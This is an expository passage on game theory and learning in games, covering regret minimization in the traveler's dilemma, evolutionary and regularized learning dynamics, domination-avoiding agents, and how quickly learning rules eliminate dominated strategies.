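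A claim of 99 only weakly dominates 100, because it earns more if the other traveler claims 99 or 100 and the same otherwise. Halpern and Pass conclude that no claim is strictly dominated, but this is true only if we compare claims in pairs. A mixture of lower claims strictly dominates 100. For example, a traveler could claim 99 about three-quarters of the time, 98 a quarter as often as 99, 97 a quarter as often as 98, and so on down to 2. If the other traveler claims 100, this mixture earns about 100.67 on average. It also beats 100 against every lower claim, though by an extremely small amount if the other traveler claims 2. Once 100 is deleted, a similar mixture dominates 99. Each round deletes only the highest remaining claim, because every lower claim is a best response to the claim just above it. After 98 rounds, both travelers claim 2, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

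Halpern and Pass report an experiment in which Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for the game with $p = 2$. Of the 51 who took part, 45 submitted a pure strategy. Among these, 38 claimed at least 90, 33 at least 95, and only 3 claimed 2. In matches against all the entries, a claim of 97 did best, averaging $85.09, and a claim of 2 did worst, averaging $3.92.

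These people certainly knew how to do the elimination. A claim of 97 survives three rounds of elimination, so it is consistent with third-order rationality, and it was far more profitable than the equilibrium claim. Their entries are strong evidence that people can reject the prediction because they doubt others will follow it.

In 1999, Monica Capra and colleagues had people play the game repeatedly with different values of $p$. According to Halpern and Pass, claims started high and stayed high when $p$ was low, but started much lower and reached the minimum after a few rounds when $p$ was high. Nash equilibrium and iterated elimination predict the minimum claim for every value of $p$ above 1, so neither can explain why the size of the penalty matters so much.

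Halpern and Pass propose iterated regret minimization as an alternative. Regret here is the difference between what a player earns from a single choice and the most they could have earned against the opponent's actual choice, whereas a learning agent's regret is measured over many rounds. A player who has no idea what the opponent will do picks a strategy that minimizes their largest possible regret.

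With $p = 2$, a claim of 2 has a regret of 97 if the other traveler claims 100, because it earns 4 and a claim of 99 would have earned 101. Every claim from 96 to 100 has a largest regret of 3, and every other claim has a larger one. If both travelers then choose only from 96 to 100 and apply the rule again, the largest regret is 2 for a claim of 97 and 3 for the others. Both therefore claim 97, which was the best entry in the game theorists' contest. For larger penalties up to 49, the rule selects $101 - 2p$, which is 81 when $p$ is 10 and 61 when $p$ is 20. For penalties of 50 or more, it selects 2. The selected claim falls as the penalty rises, which matches the direction of Capra and colleagues' results.

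Iterated regret minimization also predicts play better than equilibrium does in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. In one version, whoever stops at round $t$ gets $t$ and the other gets $t$ minus a penalty. In equilibrium, the first player stops at once, but in experiments people usually continue for a while and rarely reach the end. With 20 rounds and a penalty of 4, the first player stops at round 17 under iterated regret minimization.

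Halpern and Pass base their method on assumptions about players' beliefs that reverse the approach of Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler. Players mainly act as if the others might do anything, but they assign a very small probability to the others being rational, a much smaller one to the others being rational and believing the same about them, and so on. This seems closer to how people approach an unfamiliar game with strangers than common belief in rationality does.

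The case for claiming 97 is less convincing once players have experience. If both travelers claim 97, either could earn 98 instead of 97 by switching to 96, and a traveler who had often seen the other claim 97 would have good reason to do so. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that 97 is not the best choice for someone who knows that the other will claim 97. In Capra and colleagues' experiments, players moved down to the minimum claim as they gained experience when the penalty was high, but kept making high claims when it was low.

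## Which learning rules stop playing dominated strategies?

Agents that know nothing about each other's rationality can still end up playing only strategies that survive iterated elimination. An agent that learns from payoffs will usually find that a strictly dominated strategy does badly and give it up. Once the other agents no longer meet that strategy, any of their own strategies that were worth playing only against it begin to do badly too, and they drop those strategies. The agents don't need to know each other's payoffs, but the process works only if their learning rule reliably drops strategies that do badly.

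### Adaptive learning and strategic complements

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, studied a broad class of learning processes they call adaptive dynamics. Roughly, an adaptive player looks at the range of strategies opponents have used recently and eventually stops playing any strategy that does worse than another strategy against everything in that range. The class includes fictitious play, Bayesian learning and always playing a best response to the previous round.

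Milgrom and Roberts's main result is about games with strategic complements, in which each player's strategies run from low to high and moving higher becomes more worthwhile as the others move higher. Examples include arms races and bank runs, where each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw. They prove that if every player uses their lowest strategy that survives iterated elimination, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true if every player uses their highest. Adaptive players end up between these two equilibria.

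Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make, and each charges a price between 0 and 6. A firm that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ sells $12 - 2p + q$ units. Its profit, $p(12 - 2p + q)$, rises with $p$ until $p = 3 + q/4$ and then falls. Since $q$ is between 0 and 6, the best price is always between 3 and 4.5. So whatever the rival charges, charging 3 is better than charging anything less, and charging 4.5 is better than charging anything more. Each round of elimination narrows the range further.

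| Rounds of elimination | Lowest price left | Highest price left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.125 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 4.03 |

Adaptive firms narrow their prices in the same way without knowing each other's profits. Once both have kept their prices between 3 and 4.5 for long enough, neither has a reason to charge less than 3.75 or more than 4.125. Their prices converge to 4, the only equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts show that price competition of this kind has a single pure equilibrium under linear and several other standard forms of demand, and that adaptive learning converges to it from any starting point.

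In other games, the two equilibria are so far apart that the bounds exclude nothing. In the stag hunt, for example, if we rank the stag above the hare, both players hunt hares in the lowest equilibrium and the stag in the highest.

Milgrom and Roberts also mention a result that doesn't need strategic complements. Faruk Gul showed in 1988 that in any finite game, players who follow any of a large class of adaptive rules eventually play only rationalizable strategies.

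### The replicator dynamic

For some learning rules, we can calculate how fast a dominated strategy disappears. The replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, is a model of evolution. Imagine a large population of Row players, each of whom always uses the same pure strategy. Let $x_s$ be the share who use strategy $s$, and let $y$ be the mixture of strategies they face from Column. The shares change at the rate

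$$\dot{x}_s = x_s \Big[ u(s, y) - \sum_{r} x_r\, u(r, y) \Big].$$

A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. The equation also describes a single learning agent if we read $x_s$ as the probability that the agent plays $s$. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) derives it from a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights.

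If we divide both sides by $x_s$, the left-hand side becomes the rate of change of $\ln x_s$. The population average is the same for every strategy, so it cancels when we subtract one strategy's equation from another's. The difference between their log-shares therefore changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs.

We can use this to show that B disappears in the three-by-three game we solved by elimination. There, T pays Row 3, 0 and 2 against L, C and R, M pays 0, 3 and 2, and B always pays 1. Neither T nor M is always better than B, so we compare B with their average:

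$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln x_T + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln x_M - \ln x_B, \qquad \dot{w} = 1.5\,y_L + 1.5\,y_C + 2\,y_R - 1 \;\ge\; 0.5.$$

If all three strategies start with equal shares, $w$ starts at zero, so it is at least $t/2$ at time $t$. This means that $\sqrt{x_T x_M}\,/\,x_B \ge e^{t/2}$. The square root is at most the average of $x_T$ and $x_M$, which is at most 1/2, and so

$$x_B \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-t/2}.$$

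By time 10, the share of B is below 0.4%, whatever Column has been doing.

Suppose Column's population also follows the replicator dynamic. L earns Column $1 - 3x_B$ more than C and $2 - 5x_B$ more than R. After time 3.3, $x_B$ is below 0.1, so L earns at least 0.7 more than C and 1.5 more than R, and the shares of C and R shrink towards zero. T earns $3(y_L - y_C)$ more than M, so once L is more common than C, M's share falls relative to T's. Eventually almost all of Row's population plays T and almost all of Column's plays L. The same argument works for any number of rounds in any finite game. Once the strategies deleted in earlier rounds are rare enough, they can't change payoffs enough to reverse the dominance in the next round. Each strategy must start with a positive share, because the replicator dynamic can't introduce a strategy that nobody uses.

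### Other evolutionary dynamics

In the replicator dynamic, a strategy's growth depends linearly on its payoff. More generally, it could depend on some function $f$ of the payoff, so that

$$\dot{x}_s = x_s \Big[ f(u(s,y)) - \sum_r x_r f(u(r,y)) \Big].$$

The shape of $f$ determines which dominated strategies always disappear. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2018) collects results by John Nachbar, by Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang, and by Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull, and adds a result for concave functions. In the table, a mixed strategy counts as disappearing if the smallest share among its pure strategies tends to zero.

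| Shape of $f$ | What always disappears | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Pure strategies that a pure strategy dominates | Nachbar (1990) |
| Increasing and convex | Pure strategies that any strategy dominates, pure or mixed | Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) |
| Increasing and concave | Pure and mixed strategies that a pure strategy dominates | Viossat |
| Increasing and linear | All strictly dominated strategies | Samuelson and Zhang (1992) |

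A convex function favors strategies with variable payoffs, because its average over a high and a low payoff is greater than its value at the average payoff. In the three-by-three game, let $f$ be the square root, which is concave and so favors steady payoffs, and suppose Column plays L half the time and C the other half. T and M then each have an average growth term of $(\sqrt{3} + 0)/2$, or about 0.87, while B has $\sqrt{1} = 1$. B therefore takes over the population, even though the coin toss between T and M strictly dominates it.

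In this example, Column's behavior is chosen to help B. Hofbauer and Weibull found that dominated strategies can also survive when a population plays only against itself. They added a fourth strategy to a version of rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs such that an even mixture of the other three strictly dominates it. For suitable payoffs and a function $f$ that isn't convex, the population cycles forever from many starting points, and the fourth strategy never disappears.

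Similar failures can occur even with a linear $f$ if the population changes in discrete steps. In the discrete replicator dynamic, each strategy's share is multiplied by its payoff plus a constant, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose Column alternates between L and C, and the constant is 0.5. Over two steps, T and M each have a factor of 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, while B has 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so B takes over. If the constant is 2, T and M each have a factor of 5 × 2 = 10, while B has 3 × 3 = 9, so B disappears. Viossat explains that discrete steps make the logarithm of the factor matter, and the logarithm is concave. A large constant makes each step smaller, which brings the process closer to the continuous one.

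The exponential form of multiplicative weights also moves in steps but doesn't have this problem. Over the same two rounds, it multiplies the weights of T and M by $e^{3\eta}$ and the weight of B by $e^{2\eta}$.

### Regularized learning and noisy payoffs

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm extend the elimination result from multiplicative weights to a whole family of learning rules. The agent keeps a score $y_s$ for each strategy, which is the total payoff that strategy would have earned so far. It then plays the mixed strategy $x$ that maximizes

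$$\sum_s x_s\, y_s - h(x).$$

The penalty $h$ makes the agent spread its probability across strategies instead of putting it all on the one with the highest score. With $h(x) = \sum_s x_s \ln x_s$, the rule is multiplicative weights, and in continuous time the agent's probabilities follow the replicator dynamic.

In continuous time, every rule in this family eliminates all iteratively dominated strategies, including mixed ones, even if the players use different penalties. The dominating strategy's lead in score grows at a steady rate while the penalty stays bounded, so the lead eventually outweighs the penalty.

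The penalty does affect how quickly a dominated strategy disappears. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so if their scores start equal, defecting is ahead by at least $t$ at time $t$. Under multiplicative weights, the probability of cooperating is at most $1/(1 + e^t)$, which is 0.7% at time 5, but the probability never reaches zero. With the penalty $h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s x_s^2$, the probability is at most $(1 - t)/2$ until it reaches zero, which happens by time 1.

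These results assume that agents observe payoffs exactly. *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) adds random noise to these observations and finds that iteratively dominated strategies still disappear with probability one, however large the noise. The dominating strategy's lead grows in proportion to $t$, while the accumulated noise grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{t}$.

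In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent using multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1 cooperates with probability 1% when defecting is ahead by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. The lead grows by at least 1 per unit of time on average, so the expected time to reach that lead is at most 4.6 units, however large the noise is. More noise makes the probability of cooperating more likely to rise temporarily afterwards.

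The noise must affect only what agents observe. In evolutionary models where random events such as bad weather change the actual growth of each strategy, the known guarantees hold only if these shocks are small enough.

Bravo and Mertikopoulos also find that a high, constant learning rate eliminates dominated strategies fastest, but when payoffs are noisy, a rate that falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ gives the best guarantee on regret.

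### Domination-avoiding agents

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, look for a property that many different learning rules share and that is enough to make agents carry out iterated elimination. They start from an agent's record of play. A strategy $a$ is δ-empirically dominated by another pure strategy $a'$ up to round $t$ if $a$ has done at least as well as $a'$ in at most a fraction δ of the rounds:

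$$\big|\{\, r \le t : u_i(a, s_{-i}^r) \ge u_i(a', s_{-i}^r) \,\}\big| \le \delta t.$$

With δ = 0.01, $a'$ would have earned strictly more in at least 99% of rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, whatever its opponents do, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that in the long run it plays δ-empirically dominated strategies in at most a fraction ε of rounds.

Nisan and Zerah prove that if all the players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play any strategy removed by iterated elimination tends to zero. Here, a strategy counts as dominated only if a pure strategy dominates it.

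In Battigalli's example of two firms choosing how much to produce, domination-avoiding firms first almost stop producing 0 or 4, the outputs that elimination deletes in its first round. Producing 0.9 is better than producing 2 only when the rival produces 4, so once the share of rounds in which the rival produced 4 falls to 1%, 0.9 is 0.01-empirically dominated. As that share falls further, the firms almost stop producing 0.9 too, and then 3, so they almost always produce 2.

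The general proof is by induction. A strategy is persistent if the share of rounds in which its player uses it doesn't tend to zero. The main step shows that no pure strategy $a'$ can be better than a persistent strategy $a$ against every combination of the opponents' persistent strategies. If one were, $a$ could do as well as $a'$ only in rounds when some opponent played a non-persistent strategy, and the share of such rounds tends to zero. So for any δ, the probability that $a$ is δ-empirically dominated tends to one. If the agent kept playing $a$ in a tenth of all rounds, it would also play empirically dominated strategies in about a tenth of all rounds, which contradicts the definition of a domination-avoiding agent with ε = 1/20.

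By induction, every persistent strategy then survives every round of elimination. All persistent strategies are present before the first round. Suppose they all survive $k$ rounds. For any persistent strategy $a$ and any alternative $a'$, the main step gives a combination of the opponents' persistent strategies against which $a$ does at least as well as $a'$. That combination is still available after $k$ rounds, so $a'$ doesn't dominate $a$ in the remaining game, and $a$ survives round $k+1$.

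### Which agents qualify

To show that familiar rules are domination-avoiding, Nisan and Zerah scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be the smallest nonzero difference between the payoffs of two strategies against the same opposing choices. If $a'$ beats $a$ in all but $\delta t$ rounds, its total lead is at least

$$c(1-\delta)t - \delta t,$$

because it gains at least $c$ in each round it wins and loses at most 1 in each of the others. If $\delta = c/(2(c+1))$, the lead is at least $ct/2$. In the example with two firms, profits range from −4 to 9 and the smallest difference is 0.1, so $c$ is about 0.008 and δ about 0.004. This argument therefore applies to a strategy only after the exceptions have fallen below 0.4% of rounds.

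Players who use fictitious play stop playing dominated strategies because they choose the strategy with the highest average payoff against their opponents' past play. Once the initial counts no longer matter, they never play a strategy whose average payoff is far below the best.

Mean-based learners also stop playing dominated strategies. A learner is mean-based if its probability of playing a strategy tends to zero when that strategy's average payoff so far is clearly below another's. Examples include multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate chosen for a known number of rounds, and some rules for bandit feedback. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the agent can restart the rule repeatedly, making each run twice as long as the last.

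Multiplicative weights with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ isn't mean-based, because it gives early rounds more weight than later ones. A strategy that did well at the start can therefore keep a high probability after its average has fallen behind. Nisan and Zerah show that the rule is still domination-avoiding by considering the worst case, in which all the exceptions come first. The learning rates in the first $\delta T$ rounds add up to about $2\sqrt{\delta T}$, and those in all $T$ rounds to about $2\sqrt{T}$. The log of the ratio between the weights of $a'$ and $a$ is then at least about

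$$2\sqrt{T}\,\big[\,c - (c+1)\sqrt{\delta}\,\big].$$

This grows without limit if δ is small enough, so the probability of playing $a$ tends to zero.

Agents that minimize internal regret qualify for a different reason. Suppose such an agent played $a$ in a tenth of all rounds, although $a'$ would have earned at least $c$ more in nearly every round. Internal regret measures what the agent would have gained by playing $a'$ whenever it played $a$, so this regret would grow in proportion to time, which cannot happen if the agent minimizes it. According to Nisan and Zerah, earlier work proved that no internal-regret minimizer is mean-based, so the new definition covers important rules that the mean-based definition excludes.

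An agent is also domination-avoiding if it keeps a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of a finite number of situations, such as each possible pair of prices in the previous round. But an agent may not be domination-avoiding if it accepts a low payoff now to earn more later, or if its only guarantee is no external regret.

### When only a mixture dominates

Nisan and Zerah's theorem places no limits on play in the three-by-three game, since no pure strategy dominates another there. Domination-avoiding agents can keep playing B forever. Suppose Row alternates between B and T, while Column repeats L, C, R. T beats B except when Column plays C, and M beats B except when Column plays L, so each fails to beat B in a third of rounds. None of the other strategies they use is empirically dominated either. To make the agents domination-avoiding against all opponents, we have each agent check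 before every round after the sixth whether another strategy has beaten its next choice in at least 90% of rounds so far. If one has, the agent switches permanently to fictitious play. When these two agents play each other, neither switches, and Row plays B in half of all rounds.

But the familiar rules that Nisan and Zerah consider do stop playing B. In every round, the average of T's and M's payoffs is at least 0.5 higher than B's. After $t$ rounds, at least one of T and M must therefore be ahead of B by a total of at least $t/2$. This bounds how often Row plays B, whatever Column does. For multiplicative weights, we assume full feedback and equal starting weights.

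| Row's learning rule | How often Row plays B |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Never |
| Mean-based learning | With a probability that tends to zero |
| Multiplicative weights, constant rate $\eta$ | With probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\eta t/2}$ after $t$ rounds |
| Multiplicative weights, rate $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$ | With probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1-\sqrt{t+1}}$ after $t$ rounds |
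| No swap regret | In at most $2R$ rounds, where $R$ is Row's swap regret |

For the last row, Row could have played T in every round where it played B, or M in all of those rounds. The average gain from these two changes is at least half the number of times Row played B, so at least one of them gains that much. By definition, neither can gain more than the swap regret, so the swap regret is also at least half the number of times Row played B.

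Players using fictitious play solve the whole game quickly. If both begin with a count of 1 for each of the opponent's strategies, Row plays T and Column plays L in every round from the fourth onwards.

### Weak dominance

Learning is less reliable at removing weakly dominated strategies. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that under regularized rules, either the weakly dominated strategy disappears, or every combination of opposing strategies against which it does worse than the strategy that dominates it disappears, or both.

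In Samuelson's game from the previous section, U is better than D only against R. Suppose both players follow the replicator dynamic and start with equal probabilities. D becomes less common because Column sometimes plays R. D's decline makes L better for Column, so R becomes less common too. As R disappears, Row loses its reason to avoid D.

The equations keep the product $x_U\, x_D\, y_L$ constant at its starting value, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{8}$. When L has taken over, $y_L$ is 1, so $x_U x_D = 1/8$ and Row still plays D with probability about 0.146. By contrast, under fictitious play with positive initial counts, Row never plays D, because Row always assigns R some probability.

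Marx (1999), in *Adaptive Learning and Iterated Weak Dominance*, gives a more general result for a particular type of adaptive learning. If the process converges, the players learn to play combinations equivalent to ones that survive the iterated elimination of "nicely" weakly dominated strategies. Weak dominance is "nice" if, whenever a player gets the same payoff from the dominated strategy and the one that dominates it, every other player's payoff is also the same under both. This is the condition for order independence discussed earlier, from Marx and Swinkels (1997), *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*.

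In Samuelson's game, U doesn't nicely dominate D, because when Column plays L, Row gets 1 from either strategy but Column gets 1 if Row plays U and 0 if Row plays D. Marx's theorem therefore doesn't exclude D. In a two-player zero-sum game, all weak dominance is nice, so a process of this type can converge only to play equivalent to strategies that survive ordinary weak elimination. Marx also finds that in games with a property called weak single crossing, the strategies that survive weak elimination lie between two pure Nash equilibria, much as Milgrom and Roberts found for strict elimination in games with strategic complements.

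## Why can an agent with no regret keep playing dominated strategies, and how long does elimination take?

All the learning rules in the last section that eliminate dominated strategies do more than keep external regret low. To see why low external regret isn't enough, suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose among A1, A2, D1 and D2. They earn 1 each if they match on A1 or A2 and nothing otherwise. D1 counts as A1 and D2 as A2, but each subtracts 0.1 from its user's payoff. Row's payoffs are below, and Column's follow the same rule.

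| | Column plays A1 or D1 | Column plays A2 or D2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 |
| D1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| D2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

A1 always pays 0.1 more than D1, and A2 always pays 0.1 more than D2, so D1 and D2 are strictly dominated. If both players choose D1 in odd rounds and D2 in even rounds, they match every time and each earn 0.9 a round. A player who had always chosen A1, or always chosen A2, would have matched only half the time and earned 0.5 a round. External regret is 0.1 after the first round but negative from the second round onwards, and it is −40 after 100 rounds.

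External regret compares a player's payoff only with what each fixed strategy would have earned, and a player who stuck to one strategy would match only half the time. Swap regret also considers replacing one strategy with another wherever it was played. A player who had replaced D1 with A1 and D2 with A2 would still have matched every time and would have earned 0.1 more per round, so swap regret is 10 after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

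*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a game of this kind with a general penalty in place of 0.1. Alternating leaves no regret for any penalty up to 1/2, where the players earn only as much as a fixed strategy would. Average play is then a coarse correlated equilibrium that contains only strictly dominated strategies. The paper also gives a dominance-solvable game in which the players always receive equal payoffs, but one coarse correlated equilibrium spreads play evenly over three strategy combinations.

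### A no-regret rule that plays only dominated strategies

A no-regret rule has to keep regret low against every opponent, and always alternating D1 and D2 doesn't do that. Against an opponent who always plays A2, alternating earns an average of 0.4 a round, while A2 would earn 1.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, solve this problem by having each agent store a cycle of moves in advance, along with the payoffs it should observe at each step. The agent follows the cycle until a payoff differs from the expected one, which triggers a permanent switch to a standard no-regret algorithm. In our game, an agent has a regret of at most 1.2 when it switches, and from then on the standard algorithm's guarantee applies. The rule therefore has no regret against any opponent, but two agents that start with the same cycle will play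 D1 and D2 forever.

The construction works for any coarse correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational. After $T$ rounds, the gap between average play and the equilibrium is proportional to $1/T$, and no agent uses another's payoffs. In one example, two drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals the number of drivers on it. Either driver can also add a pointless detour that takes less than 1/2. If they take different roads, swap every day and always add the detour, each travels for 1 plus the length of the detour. A driver who always took the same road without the detour would average 1.5.

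Theorists value coarse correlated equilibrium in games like this one because they can prove that its total cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible total. The drivers are in such an equilibrium even though they make a strictly dominated choice every day. Piliouras and colleagues also find that proximal correlated equilibrium, a stricter concept that standard gradient-based algorithms reach, allows dominated strategies.

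These algorithms are very contrived, and Piliouras and colleagues call them "adversarially selected". Someone who knows the game has to choose the cycle and give both agents matching scripts before play begins. The theorem shows that proving agents have no regret isn't enough to rule out their playing dominated strategies, but we can infer little from it about what commonly used algorithms will do.

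### What standard no-regret rules do instead

As we saw in the last section, multiplicative weights abandons strictly dominated strategies such as D1 and D2 whatever the opponent does. Regret matching, another common rule, chooses only strategies with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk explain why this eventually rules out dominated strategies. Suppose a player's largest regret is ε per round. The best fixed strategy would have earned ε more per round than the player did, and any strategy with positive regret would have earned at least slightly more. So every strategy with positive regret is within ε of the best response to the opponent's average play. D1 always earns 0.1 less than A1, so a regret-matching player never chooses D1 once the largest regret falls below 0.1 per round.

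When no regret is positive, as in our example, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk have the player repeat one fixed strategy. If that strategy were D1, the regret for A1 would rise by 0.1 every round until it became positive, and the player would then use regret matching. They prove that in two-player dominance-solvable games, average play under rules of this kind converges to the only Nash equilibrium.

*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a condition under which no-regret players eventually stop using iteratively dominated strategies. A player must give zero probability to any strategy whose regret is negative and lower than another strategy's. The alternating players break this condition because they keep playing D1 after 100 rounds, when their regret is −50 for D1 and −40 for A1.

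A set of strategies is closed under better replies if any player who deviates from it loses by doing so. Boone and Mertikopoulos prove in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* that, under regularized learning, these are exactly the sets that are stable and attract nearby current play. In our game, both players choosing A1 is such a set, but D1 and D2 together are not, because a player gains by switching to A1 or A2. Once play is close to such a set, multiplicative weights approaches it at a geometric rate and rules with the squared penalty from the last section reach it in a finite number of rounds, but getting close can take much longer.

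### Survival in evolving populations

Dominated strategies can also survive in evolutionary models, for a different reason. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) begins with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss costs 2 and a draw earns 0. In the Smith dynamic, people occasionally compare their own strategy with another and switch at a rate proportional to what they would gain. In this game, the population keeps cycling under that dynamic.

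They then add a fourth strategy, Twin, which is identical to Scissors. Scissors and Twin attract newcomers at the same rate, and each loses the same fraction of its users, so their shares become equal. Lowering Twin's payoff by a small amount $d$ makes Scissors strictly dominate it but barely changes how the population moves. For small enough $d$, Twin's share keeps returning to more than 1/6 from most starting points.

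Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated how large $d$ can be before Twin becomes rare. They also tried the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which people compare a strategy's payoff with the population average instead of with their own payoff.

| Twin's share repeatedly reaches at least | Largest $d$, Smith | Largest $d$, Brown–von Neumann–Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
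| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The dominated strategy Twin survives because of innovation, which means that people can adopt a strategy nobody is using if it is a best response. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, trace the effect to an advantage for rare strategies. Suppose 30% of people use Scissors, which currently pays 1, and 3% use Twin, which pays 0.9. Under the Smith dynamic, people earning 0 switch to Twin 90% as often as to Scissors. Because Twin has a tenth as many users, these switches increase its share nine times as fast as Scissors' share in percentage terms.

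Under the replicator dynamic, people have to meet someone who uses a strategy before they can copy it. Twin therefore attracts only 9% as many newcomers as Scissors and becomes rarer relative to Scissors. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat also find plausible forms of imitation that favor either rare or common strategies, and these let dominated strategies survive too.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem shows that for every dynamic meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives. The conditions are that growth rates change continuously with payoffs and shares, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster, the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and there is innovation. The replicator dynamic eliminates dominated strategies and falls outside the theorem because it lacks innovation, but a slightly weakened Twin survives even under a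 mixture of 90% replicator and 10% Smith. Switching only to exact best responses also eliminates dominated strategies, but it violates continuity because a tiny change in payoffs can change which strategy everyone switches to.

For a dominated strategy to survive, play must also never settle. If it did, payoffs would stop changing and people would find the best strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that anyone who notices that a strategy is dominated will avoid it, but they argue that in a large, complicated game people may not know enough about payoffs to notice.

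### Why elimination can take exponentially long

Even rules that are certain to eliminate dominated strategies may be too slow to be useful. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. The market has equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-quality cars. Buyers value them at \$1,000, \$500 and \$0, and their owners at \$800, \$400 and \$0, but only the owners can tell them apart. Buyers therefore won't pay more than the average value of \$500. At that price, owners of high-quality cars won't sell, which lowers the average to \$250. Owners of medium-quality cars then leave too, and only worthless cars remain.

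People who understand the market can work this out in advance. Agents that learn from payoffs have to go through each stage, and earlier stages leave them with misleading records. Suppose it costs \$1 to list a car. An owner who once sold a medium-quality car for \$500 is \$99 ahead, so listing will look better than staying out until 99 attempts have failed.

Wu and colleagues prove their lower bound with a simpler game, which they call "diamond in the rough". Each player picks a whole number from 1 to $K$ and earns that number, unless it is too high. Row's number is too high if it exceeds Column's by more than 1, and Column's is too high if it exceeds Row's at all. A player whose number is too high loses $c$. (Wu and colleagues also rescale the payoffs, which we can ignore here.) With $K = 3$ and $c = 10$, the payoffs are:

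| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| 3 | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Row's action 2 dominates action 1. Once Row's action 1 is eliminated, Column's action 2 dominates action 1, then Row's action 3 dominates action 2, and finally Column's action 3 dominates action 2. Both players end up with 3, their best possible result. In general, elimination takes $2K - 2$ rounds.

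Suppose both players use fictitious play with no initial counts and choose the lower number when two are tied. They both start with 1. In that round, Column's 2 would have lost 10 while 1 earned 1, so 2 is 11 points behind. Row moves to 2 in the next round, and Column's 2 then gains only 1 point per round on Column's 1, so it takes 12 such rounds to get ahead. Column therefore plays 1 for 13 rounds in all. In each of them, Row's 3 falls 12 points further behind Row's 2, for a total of 156 points, which it can make up at only one point per round.

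| Change | First round with the new number |
|---|---|
| Row moves from 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Column moves from 1 to 2 | 14 |
| Row moves from 2 to 3 | 171 |
| Column moves from 2 to 3 | 2,200 |

After the first few rounds, each change takes at least 12 times as long to arrive as the one before. If the players can choose numbers up to 5, they don't both reach 5 until round 95,059,250.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for dual averaging, which is essentially the family of score-based rules from the last section, including fictitious play and multiplicative weights. If $K$ is at least 3, $c$ is at least $3K^2$ and the learning rate never increases, then with probability at least 1/4, one of the players gives essentially no weight to $K$ in any of the first $3^{K-2}$ rounds, which is about 387 million rounds for $K = 20$. The result holds even with full feedback, so a lack of information doesn't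 explain the delay.

Nisan and Zerah show that fictitious play and multiplicative weights, among other rules, are domination-avoiding. Every strategy eliminated in this game is dominated by a pure strategy, so their theorem about long-run play applies, but agents may need many rounds to reach the behavior it describes.

Agents with low swap regret can be just as slow. Column's 2 is better than 1 only if Row plays 1 less than one time in $c + 2$. So if Row still plays 1 with a tiny probability, that can justify Column playing 1 roughly $c$ times as often, which can justify Row playing 2 even more often, and so on. With $K = c = 10$, play can be within $10^{-9}$ of satisfying the conditions for correlated equilibrium without either player ever reaching 10. The fastest swap-regret algorithm that Wu and colleagues cite needs about $10^{13}$ rounds to guarantee even that accuracy.

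### Speeding up elimination by forgetting

Wu and colleagues' solution is to give old payoffs less weight. Their algorithm, Exp3-DH, is a version of multiplicative weights for bandit feedback, and the letters DH stand for "diminishing history". If $\tilde u_s(t)$ is the agent's estimate of what strategy $s$ would have earned in round $t$, the strategy's score changes by the rule

$$y_s(t+1) = \left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^{\beta} y_s(t) + \tilde u_s(t).$$

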